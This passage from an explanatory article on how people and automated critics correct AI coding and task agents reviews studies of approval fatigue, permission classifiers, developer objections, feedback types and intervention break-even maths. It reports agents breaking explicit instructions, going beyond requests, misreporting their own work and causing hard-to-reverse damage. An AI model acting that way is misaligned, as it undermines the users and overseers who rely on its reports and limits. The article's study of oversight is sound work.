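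A Claude model classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations. The study doesn't connect interruptions to results, so it gives no estimate of the recovery rate r or the disruption rate d. Few interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

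### A dangerous command among routine ones

When approval requests are frequent, people can stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Auto mode replaces most requests with a classifier that checks each tool call and blocks actions that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

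The command was rejected by 143 testers, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed level.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. In this setting, requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with the classifier alone to only 89.6%.

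It's unclear how far these results apply to ordinary work. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, though it may also reflect who got that far, since people who click through requests without reading them reach their fiftieth request sooner. The published comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and we can't tell how many safe commands each side would have blocked.

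Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Its data from real sessions favors auto mode too. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model did the grading.

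The same announcement reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, since a plan arrives at a natural pause and covers the whole task. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval. The rejection rates therefore don't measure attention, although the tester experiment makes it likely that many people approve commands by reflex. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

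The main limitation for error correction is that a wrong action need not be dangerous. The double conversion at step 5 of the revenue run is an ordinary edit to a local file, so a classifier of this kind has no reason to block it. It might intervene at step 7, when the agent writes to the shared database, but by then the agent has been working under a false assumption for four steps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

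### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied corrections in 20,574 real coding sessions that developers had made public, some in a code editor and others on the command line. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

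An episode could have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the developer objected to | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
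| Misdiagnosing the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Running a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Developers most often complained that the agent had ignored something they had already said. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Developers can notice such violations fairly easily because they know what instructions they gave. Step 3 of the revenue run was a misdiagnosis, which is harder to notice. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of misdiagnoses to agents acting before gathering enough information, as when an agent treats a build failure in one file as a problem with the cache.

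In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. These severity labels are rough, since the model matched human experts on them only 64% of the time. The damage figures also leave out errors that no developer noticed, which are the most likely to reach a finished product.

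The logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3%. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The data include only episodes in which a developer objected, so the 3.0% does not measure how often agents correct themselves overall. In the desktop and web tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, agents repaired about half of their errors without human help.

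Most objections probably come after the agent has finished its turn. Tang and colleagues cite Joachim Baumann and colleagues' analysis of command-line sessions, in which users interrupted the agent mid-turn in 5% of interactions but objected to its output in 41% of turns. The 5% figure is close to Anthropic's. By the time a person objects to a finished answer, the agent has often built several steps on the mistake.

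Damage spread further on the command line, where the agent works more independently, than inside an editor. Of the damaging command-line episodes, 31.0% affected the state of the project, such as its published version, and 7.8% affected outside systems, compared with 12.7% and 1.6% in an editor. The two settings also differ in the agents and tasks involved, so independence may not be the whole cause.

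Users made fewer objections per turn between February 2025 and April 2026, but larger shares of those objections were about broken instructions and agents' inaccurate reports of their own work. False reports especially hinder correction because people use the agent's account to decide where to look. If the analyst is wrongly told at step 8 that currency conversion caused the shortfall, she has little reason to open the import log.

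### How much a correction has to contain

A person who notices an error may know the right answer, or only where the problem lies, or only that something is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared these three cases in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash planted an error in each answer, such as reversing a condition so that a program would proceed only if the user was *not* an administrator. It also wrote three pieces of feedback on the error. A larger and a smaller model then had to improve the faulty answer.

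| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini's gains look small because it fixed all but 13.7% of errors without feedback. Telling it only that it was wrong cut those remaining failures by a quarter, naming the problem cut them by almost half, and giving the fix cut them by about two thirds. The smaller model depended more on being given the fix.

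The feedback in this test was always correct, and each answer contained a planted error. In an agent run, "that's wrong" also doesn't identify which of many steps the person means, so vague feedback probably helps less there. Microsoft's guide advises against messages such as "try again" or "fix it". It recommends finding the earliest point where the work went wrong, then stating the expected result, the limits of the change and how to test it.

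Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. With the feedback, Gemini resolved 89% of the issues instead of 70%, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53% instead of 26%. These figures are less reliable, because a model graded the repairs and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers on this material.

The researchers selected cases where the revision with feedback fixed the error and the revision without it did not, then asked a stronger model which revision was better. For Gemini's revisions, the stronger model chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and in only 34% of the cases from real conversations. It often preferred a better-written answer that still contained the error. A team that relies on a model to grade its corrections may therefore underestimate how much people contribute.

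### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

These forms of correction all assume a person who can recognise a mistake. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the current design of agents erodes this ability ("oversight degrades the overseer").

They first argue that supervising an agent is demanding. Users have their own task to do, and must also judge each action, follow a plan that may change, and foresee side effects, all from text that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Repeated approval requests tire people and encourage quick judgements. The agent also does the work that would otherwise have kept the user in practice. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The better a machine handles routine work, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator is left with the unusual cases that require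 the most skill.

Mitchell and colleagues add that one user's tiredness could affect later users, because developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether people approve of their work. If tired people approve whatever reads well, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next mistake harder to notice.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. The tester experiment supports the claim about fatigue, but it found a decline over one session, which a break might cure, and doesn't show that skill decays over months. For lasting decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early work such as a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present no new measurements. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt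 more often suggests that they are still watching, but it can't show whether they catch the errors that matter.

One reply is that people should stop approving single actions and save their attention for plans and exceptions. Anthropic argues for this in its usage study, saying that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The tester results make such rules hard to defend as a safeguard for long sessions.

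Reviewing a plan can also miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A plan for the revenue task might be to read the log, find the cause, correct it and rerun the report. The analyst would be right to approve this plan, but the agent could follow it exactly and still misread the log. Reviewing the diagnosis after step 3, before the agent edits anything, would be more useful than reviewing either the plan or the individual commands.

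People can attend to exceptions only if something picks them out. The agent's questions do this only when it is unsure, and the auto-mode classifier looks for danger. Claude Code has an optional feature closer to what the revenue case needs, in which a second agent rereads the conversation from time to time and shows the user a short note if, for example, a result may be off. The working agent doesn't see the note unless the user passes it on, so a false alarm takes a moment of the user's time but doesn't disturb the run. The second agent has no tools, so it can't check its suspicion against the data.

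Mitchell and colleagues accept much of the case for moving attention. They recommend fixed limits within which an agent may act without asking, automated checks for anything that needs no human judgement, and review of related changes as a batch. But they argue that better tools are not enough, because the person using them must also stay competent. They propose that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between duties, and write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Having to name a likely cause before reading the agent's diagnosis might well have led the analyst to think of the import.

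They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the supervisor catches, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers. An employer could schedule a break or further training when a supervisor misses an error. Mitchell and colleagues caution that the practice is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of vigilance may stop working once people have a reason to aim for a good score.

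## Deciding whether stepping in will help

A supervisor who spots a mistake still has to decide whether to act on it. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied repaired about half of their errors on their own. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends guidance to coding agents, and some of that guidance arrived after the agent had already recovered. Late advice may only waste a little time, but a correction can also derail a run that was going well. The decision therefore depends on how many failing runs an intervention rescues and how many good ones it derails.

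### Rescued and spoiled tasks

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's results on the same tasks when it worked alone and when a critic could interrupt it. The results below are from one round of 100 HotpotQA questions with an agent built on Qwen-3-8B.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 35 | 7 | 42 |
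| Succeeds alone | 11 | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The intervention rescued 7 tasks and spoiled 11, a net loss of 4. The baseline failure rate p is 42%, the recovery rate r is 7/42, or 17%, and the disruption rate d is 11/58, or 19%. Rescued tasks make up a share p·r of all tasks and spoiled ones a share (1 − p)·d, so

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Intervention helps when p·r is greater than d − p·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, and therefore

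p > d / (r + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. In this example it is 53%, but the agent failed only 42% of the time. For a single set of tasks, comparing 7 with 11 leads to the same conclusion with less work. The rates help when a team wants to know what would happen if failures were more or less common, provided r and d stay the same.

Liu and Meng reach the same inequality for repeated self-correction. Their rule is to continue only while ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc), where Acc is the current accuracy. Substituting r for ECR, d for EIR and 1 − p for Acc gives r/d > (1 − p)/p, which is equivalent to p·r > (1 − p)·d. The break-even rate d/(r + d) is also where the failure rate settles in the two-state calculation.

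Liu and Meng's version shows why strong agents are hard to help. Reitich calculates that if an agent already succeeds on 75% of tasks, the share of failing tasks that an intervention rescues (r) must be more than 3 times the share of succeeding tasks that it disrupts (d). If the agent succeeds on 95%, r must be more than 19 times d, so a disruption rate above 5.3% does net harm even if the intervention rescues every failing task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

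### A worked pilot

On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, the Qwen agent failed about 89% of the time. From a pilot with 50 tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The break-even failure rate was then 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Since the agent failed more often than that, the formula predicted a gain:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

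With the same r and d but a failure rate of 43%, the result would be 0.052 − 0.319, a loss of about 27 percentage points. The intervention would spoil far more tasks because more of them would have succeeded without it.

The Qwen agent's average failure rate on HotpotQA was 43%, but intervention lowered its performance there by only 2 to 7 points. The prediction of 27 was wrong because d was much lower on HotpotQA than on ALFWorld. Vasudev and colleagues warn that estimates from one kind of task probably won't apply to another.

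Chance may explain part of the high disruption rate on ALFWorld. An agent that solves 11% of its tasks may solve some of them by luck, and would fail those on a second attempt even without intervention. Any two unassisted runs of the same tasks will therefore show some apparent rescues and disruptions. On average these cancel out, so p·r = (1 − p)·d and the break-even rate equals p. In this pilot, an intervention with no effect would have had a break-even rate of about 89%, not far from the 82% the researchers found.

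### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, labelling each step by whether its run eventually succeeded. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. This is the same measure as the AUC reported for activation probes. Here it measures how well the critic ranks single steps from failing and successful runs, but not how many sound runs will trigger an alarm at a given threshold or how the agent will respond.

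The critic judged each action of three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. If it estimated a probability of failure above 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. The rollback version undid the latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The append version left the action in place, warned that it "may lead to task failure" and asked the agent to reconsider. The researchers tried each version with the critic's raw scores and with scores rescaled to reduce overconfidence, making four variants.

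| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with intervention, lowest to highest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
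| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant improved any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotpotQA even with the least harmful variant, and 30 on GAIA. The clearest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with appended warnings and raw scores. Its p-value was 0.014, but Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence only of the effect's direction, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points. The gain was also the best result among four variants. Rollback had looked better in the pilot, where it gained 4.7 points, but it gained at most 2.1 in the full test.

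A high failure rate alone does not make intervention worthwhile. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, yet every variant of the intervention lowered its score, although with only 30 tasks these losses could be due to chance. In a further test, Qwen failed 90% of tasks that required it to write software patches in a single attempt, without tools. Intervention either changed nothing or lowered the score by 2.2 points. Because a retry gave the model no new information, r was close to zero and the break-even failure rate was close to 100%.

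### Interrupting an agent that already has the answer

On HotpotQA, the agent had solved every spoiled task at step 0 or 1, counting from zero, when left alone. One question asked which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened at once and it began to search. The search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. In another case, the agent first guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals. After three interventions, it looked the question up and found that its guess was wrong. In both cases, the interruption made the agent search instead of answering from memory, which helps only if its memory is wrong.

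The researchers recommend allowing no intervention before step 2, which recovered 2 to 3 points. But HotpotQA agents often answer almost immediately, so early interruptions can disrupt most of their successes. An agent that works for fifty steps may be vulnerable at other times. On ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the Qwen agent's gain, leaving it at 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with rollback.

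The critic also intervened far too often, so its AUROC is not reassuring. In the round of 100 questions shown above, it intervened at least three times on 78 tasks, although only 42 would have failed without it. Therefore, Qwen could have solved at least 36 of those 78 tasks alone.

Vasudev and colleagues attribute MiniMax's collapse partly to the number of interruptions. Rescaling the scores reduced interruptions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task for GLM, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. However, with rollback and raw scores, GLM was interrupted 2.50 times per task and its average success was the same as without any intervention. The difference must therefore come mainly from how the two agents respond to interruptions.

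### Whether a better threshold would help

Raising the threshold for intervening should disrupt fewer runs that would have succeeded, but also save fewer that would have failed. The researchers tested six thresholds for Qwen on HotpotQA, using rollback and rescaled scores. Without intervention, the agent succeeded on 57% of tasks.

| Alarm threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
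| Success | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

No setting beat leaving the agent alone. The figures go up and down without a clear pattern, so differences of a few points between neighbouring thresholds are probably noise. Intervening at random as often as the critic did at a threshold of 0.6 gave 49%, barely below the critic's 51%. Intervening only after step 5 gave 53%.

A critic can predict well which runs will fail and still be little help in deciding whether to step in. If each training step was labelled with the outcome of its whole run, the critic could learn to recognise hard questions without learning which actions were wrong. Undoing the latest action when the critic predicts failure may therefore remove a sound step.

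In principle, the break-even inequality also applies to a single alarm, with p as the probability that this particular run will fail if left alone. The threshold for p should then be d/(r + d), with r and d measured on similar runs. This requires accurate probabilities, and the runs most certain to fail may also be the hardest to rescue. ReCoF, a system built by Duan and colleagues, reads up to five recent steps and predicts whether the agent will repair its error unaided. It scored 9% higher than the best earlier method on a standard classification measure. Its predictions can prevent needless interruptions, but they don't show whether help would work when the agent can't recover alone.

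### Vague warnings and specific evidence

Elimelech and colleagues raised accuracy with symbolic checks. Their messages contain two values that disagree, so the model can recalculate and find the problem. A warning that an action may lead to failure gives the model nothing to check, so an agent that acts on it has to choose a different action, even if its first choice was right.

Giving a model more text when stepping in doesn't reliably help. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote for each alarm. Qwen's success on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57% without intervention, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. A fluent explanation may only make a false alarm more persuasive. Reitich found a similar risk in programming. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of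 them, and it broke 100 when it also received material on the task from another model.

The wording of the warning doesn't explain all of the harm either. Without the warning, the append version should not affect the agent's run, yet Qwen scored 52.0%, five points below its baseline. Either the control program had some other effect or the difference was due to chance.

Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, compared vague and exact feedback more directly. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 school mathematics problems and got 124 right. It then reviewed each answer under three conditions. In the first, it received only a general request to review. In the second, the request also listed every false equation that an exact calculator had found. In the third, called scoped feedback, the request listed a false equation only if a second model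 judged that the solution asserted it, since a proof by contradiction may state a false equation in order to reject it.

| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired (of 76) | Right answers spoiled (of 124) | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General review | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| All false equations | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Scoped | 1 | 0 | 125 |

Exact feedback can evidently do harm, but a general request to review did almost none in this test. One possible reason is that the request, unlike the critic's warning, doesn't predict failure. The counts are too small to rank the methods, since even zero spoiled answers out of 124 is compatible with a true disruption rate of up to 2.9%.

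*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for specific feedback, comparing hundreds of combinations of models, instructions and harnesses. Returning execution errors to the model and allowing retries never lowered a score by five points or more in 96 comparisons. On SQuAD, a reading test, this feedback helped Qwen3.5-9B fix 76.9% of the failures that had left a visible error signal, but only 1.3% of the others. Nearly all of these fixes were to the format of an answer. Asking for one more revision without information about the outcome doubled the number of tokens, but it raised the score by five points or more in only 7 of 96 comparisons.

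Specific checks can also help with only a limited share of failures, because many failures contain nothing they can detect. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation that could be located in only 32.9% of failed solutions to mathematics problems. One failed solution multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never calls for, and calculates correctly from there. Apart from rescues by chance, a check that acts only on false equations could recover at most about 33% of such a set.

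Vasudev and colleagues left several better designs untested. They trained critics with 14 billion parameters, which predicted failure no better than the small one, but used only the small critic in their intervention experiments. None of the critics could explain what was wrong and why, as a strong general model might, and no intervention supplied a missing fact, as a person can. Whether an intervention helps may depend as much on the agent as on the message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents whose users updated a request partway through. Claude Opus succeeded on 70 tasks that it had failed without the interruption, and a Mistral model did so on 27. Those updates contained new information, so they resemble a user's correction more than a critic's warning.

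### Choosing among finished runs

An agent can also use extra computation to attempt the task more than once, without interruption, and keep the best result. Vasudev and colleagues compared this approach with intervening mid-run on HotpotQA. They calculated results for a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, and for a perfect judge that chose the better of two finished runs.

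| Agent | Success alone | Perfectly targeted intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

With a perfect critic, d is zero and the gain is p·r. MiniMax gained 4.0 points with a failure rate of 36%, which implies that rollback rescued only 11% of its failing tasks. The real critic caused an overall loss of 26 points, so it must have spoiled about 47% of the tasks that MiniMax could solve. At these rates, intervention breaks even when about 81% of tasks would otherwise fail. The paper's pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA give a rescue rate of 12% and a spoiling rate of 35% for MiniMax, but they also show that intervention harms MiniMax more than any other agent.

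The low ceiling is specific to this kind of intervention, because a more useful message could raise r. The table also suggests that the rollbacks added little. A perfect choice between two runs gained 11 points for Qwen, so a plain second run must have succeeded on about 11 tasks in 100 that the first had failed, while rollback rescued fewer than 8. The second run would also have failed on about 11 tasks that the first had solved, as many as the intervention spoiled in the round of 100 questions. Much of the apparent disruption for Qwen may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, but MiniMax's loss is far too large to explain that way.

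Real judges capture only part of the possible gain. *FunDM* (2026) tested selection on 100 programming tasks where some finished runs passed and others failed. Choosing at random would solve 54.9 tasks on average and choosing perfectly would solve all 100, while a language model judge solved 74. Vasudev and colleagues' critic did worse. On tasks where one run succeeded and another failed, it picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

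A judge can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the break-even inequality applies to selection too. When Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose between two answers by Llama 3.2 to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, r was 12% and d was 1.6%. At these rates, selection helps when more than about 12% of the first answers are wrong. The low d may partly result from the judge favoring whichever answer appears first. In a smaller test with four candidates, moving the original answer out of first place raised d from 1.7% to 8.4% and r from 26% to 35%.

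Several complete runs cost more than one, though not always in proportion to the number of runs. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost of each run by dropping old tool output from the context. Three such runs gained 10.5 points on terminal tasks at 1.9 times the cost of one ordinary run. A larger obstacle is that real environments often can't be copied. Two copies of the revenue agent might each write to the finance database before anyone could choose between them.

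*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by selecting each action before it runs. The agent's model proposes four or eight actions, a second model selects one, and only that action runs. The rejected proposals never enter the context, so the agent doesn't have to respond to criticism. This improved results on terminal tasks by 5 to 10%, while two proposals per step gave almost no gain. However, the selecting model was stronger than the agent's own and would have solved more of the tasks by itself. Bhandari and colleagues call the method more of a thought experiment than a practical approach because of the computation it needs.

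### Running a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on an intervention. The procedure below adds some precautions based on the other evidence.

1. Draw tasks from the work the agent will actually do, and fix the rule for success in advance. A different mix of tasks can change r and d. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, rates averaged over all difficulty levels predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on the same mix, but missed by 7 points on average when all the problems came from one level.

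2. Run every task with and without the intervention, using the same model, instructions, tools, starting state and step limit. Also run the agent alone a second time, to see how many outcomes change by chance.

3. Count the tasks in each of the four cells. For each intervention, record the step at which it occurred, and for each failure, whether the agent gave a wrong result or none.

4. Calculate p, r, d and the break-even rate, with a margin of error for each. Switch the intervention on only if p is clearly above break-even.

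5. Repeat the pilot when the agent, the message or the kind of work changes.

When most tasks fail, d is estimated from very few cases. The percentages from the ALFWorld pilot are consistent with 50 tasks run three times each, in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times and the intervention spoiled 9 of those successes. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for d would extend from about 30% to 80%. This uncertainty has a limited effect on the predicted gain while failures remain common, because d applies to only 11% of the runs. With r fixed at 12%, the gain would be between about 2 and 7 points. If the agent improved and failed only 43% of the time, the same interval for d would mean a loss of 12 to 40 points.

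The recovery rate was also uncertain. The intervention apparently rescued 16 of the 134 failing runs and caused 9 successful runs to fail, so only 25 outcomes changed. If it had no net effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur about 23% of the time. The pilot was therefore weak evidence, although the direction it showed was correct.

To measure d, the rate at which the intervention spoils runs that would have succeeded, a team can collect unassisted runs and repeat only the successful tasks with the intervention, along with a sample of the failures. This gives a more precise estimate without intervening in hundreds of runs that would fail anyway. At a success rate of 11%, about 450 unassisted runs would yield 50 successes, and existing logs may already contain them. An agent that rarely fails needs a larger sample of successes, because even a small d can cancel the gain.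 If the intervention spoils none of 50 successes, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

A small pilot can be enough when the differences are large. Jin and colleagues used 20 labelled tasks per benchmark to decide whether to switch to a stronger model. This gave better results at lower cost than always using the stronger model. Deciding separately for each task did no better than a simple fixed setup.

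### When failures differ in cost

The inequality so far treats every failure as equally bad. If rescuing a task is worth G and spoiling one costs H, intervention helps when p·r·G > (1 − p)·d·H, and the break-even failure rate becomes

d·H / (r·G + d·H).

Suppose the finance team needs ten hours to clean up false revenue figures, while the analyst needs only one hour to restart a sound run that was interrupted unnecessarily. With the recovery and disruption rates from the ALFWorld pilot, the break-even failure rate falls from 82% to 0.56/(1.2 + 0.56), or 32%. But if the interrupted agent goes on to publish false figures, the unnecessary interruption also leads to ten hours of cleanup, and the break-even rate returns to 82%.

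An intervention can also change the kind of failure. With intervention, the share of HotpotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Its correct answers fell from 64% to between 35 and 38%, so its wrong answers must have fallen from about 33% to between 15 and 19%. The critic that lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 26 points therefore also roughly halved its wrong answers. That would be an improvement for a user who loses more than about three times as much from a wrong answer as from no answer.

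A team has to subtract the cost of the critic and the extra steps from the gain. If stepping in raises the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, as predicted from the ALFWorld pilot, each additional success costs about 22 times the extra expense per task. At the 2.8 points measured in the full test, each additional success costs about 36 times the extra expense per task.

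## Choosing where to resume and undoing what was done

After deciding to intervene, a corrector has to choose how much of the run to keep. Continuing from the current step keeps the error, while restarting discards the correct work along with it. The corrector can also go back to an earlier step and keep only the work done up to that point. Whether that is better depends on how often the system succeeds from there and on whether anyone can undo what the system has done since.

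### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix is the share of fresh continuations from it that succeed. A developer can estimate it by sampling continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does to label training steps. The value of an empty prefix, V₀, is the success rate of a restart.

Averaged over everything the model might write next, the value after a step equals the value before it. But a run that fails starts at V₀ and ends at zero, so its value must fall, either at one bad step or gradually. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this fall in Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to 2026 AIME problems. They cut each solution at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 continuations from each cut. In the solutions they present, the value was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. With 16 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error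 of 12.5 percentage points, so only large drops are detectable.

Resuming from a point before the drop preserves useful work and barely lowers the chance of success, but most continuations from later points fail, so a restart is often better there. If V₀ itself is close to zero, resuming from a different point will rarely help, and the model needs new information instead.

The value also depends on how many tokens the model has left. Jeon and colleagues counted the retained text against the original limit, which was 8,192 tokens in their main experiments. A cut at 90% of a full-length solution would leave only about 800 tokens to finish it. Some of the drop may therefore come from a lack of tokens rather than an error.

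### Tokens saved and chances lost

Suppose a model uses 8,000 tokens per attempt at a problem and succeeds 40% of the time. One attempt fails because of a mistake shortly after token 3,000.

| Resume from | New tokens | Chance of success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 8,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| Token 3,000 | 5,000 | 45% | 11,100 |
| Token 6,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 20,000 |

Resuming at token 3,000 uses fewer tokens than a restart and is more likely to succeed. Resuming at token 6,000 uses a quarter as many tokens as a restart but succeeds a quarter as often, so the two use the same number of tokens per success on average. In general, resuming from a cut uses fewer tokens per success than a restart if the cut's value divided by V₀ is greater than the fraction of tokens still to be generated.

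A developer could use 8,000 tokens to restart once, with a 40% chance of success, or to run four continuations from token 6,000, with a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one is right. With four continuations, someone would also have to recognise the right answer among them.

Measuring these values during a run takes too much computation, so a practical system has to predict a good cut. Trying ten cuts with 16 continuations each means generating 160 partial solutions to correct one.

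### A small network that picks the cut

Jeon and colleagues built such a system, UPTURN, which corrects finished solutions without retraining the model that wrote them. It uses two small networks that read the internal activations of a separate 0.6-billion-parameter language model.

1. Gate. A network with 66,000 parameters estimates whether the final answer is right. Solutions that score below 0.4 go on to correction, as do all solutions without an answer.

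2. Cut. A network with 130,000 parameters, called the head, scores every paragraph break, and the system cuts at the break with the highest score. Failed solutions had 11 such breaks on average, with a median of 5.

3. Message. The system closes the model's output at the cut, adds a new user turn that reads "Resolve this concisely." and lets the model reply.

4. Replacement. The new solution replaces the old one. The prefix and the continuation together must fit within the original token limit.

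Training the head required no labels for individual steps. For each failed solution to a training problem, the system sampled up to eight cuts, generated eight continuations from each and checked only the final answers. The reward for a cut was the share of its continuations that reached the right answer, and training favoured cuts whose reward was above the average for the same solution. The head therefore learned to predict prefix value, measured with the message in place. Its score for a break depends only on the text before that break, so a later mistake can't affect it. The head is a tiny network, but training it took a lot of computing, with up to 64 continuations for every failed solution.

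The researchers also tried an inline format, in which the system appends the message to the model's own unfinished text. The model then succeeded about as often as it did with no message, whether the added text was "Wait", "turtle" or a full instruction. Training a separate head for inline messages did not raise success to the level of the new-turn format. The next section compares the new-turn format with other ways of delivering a correction.

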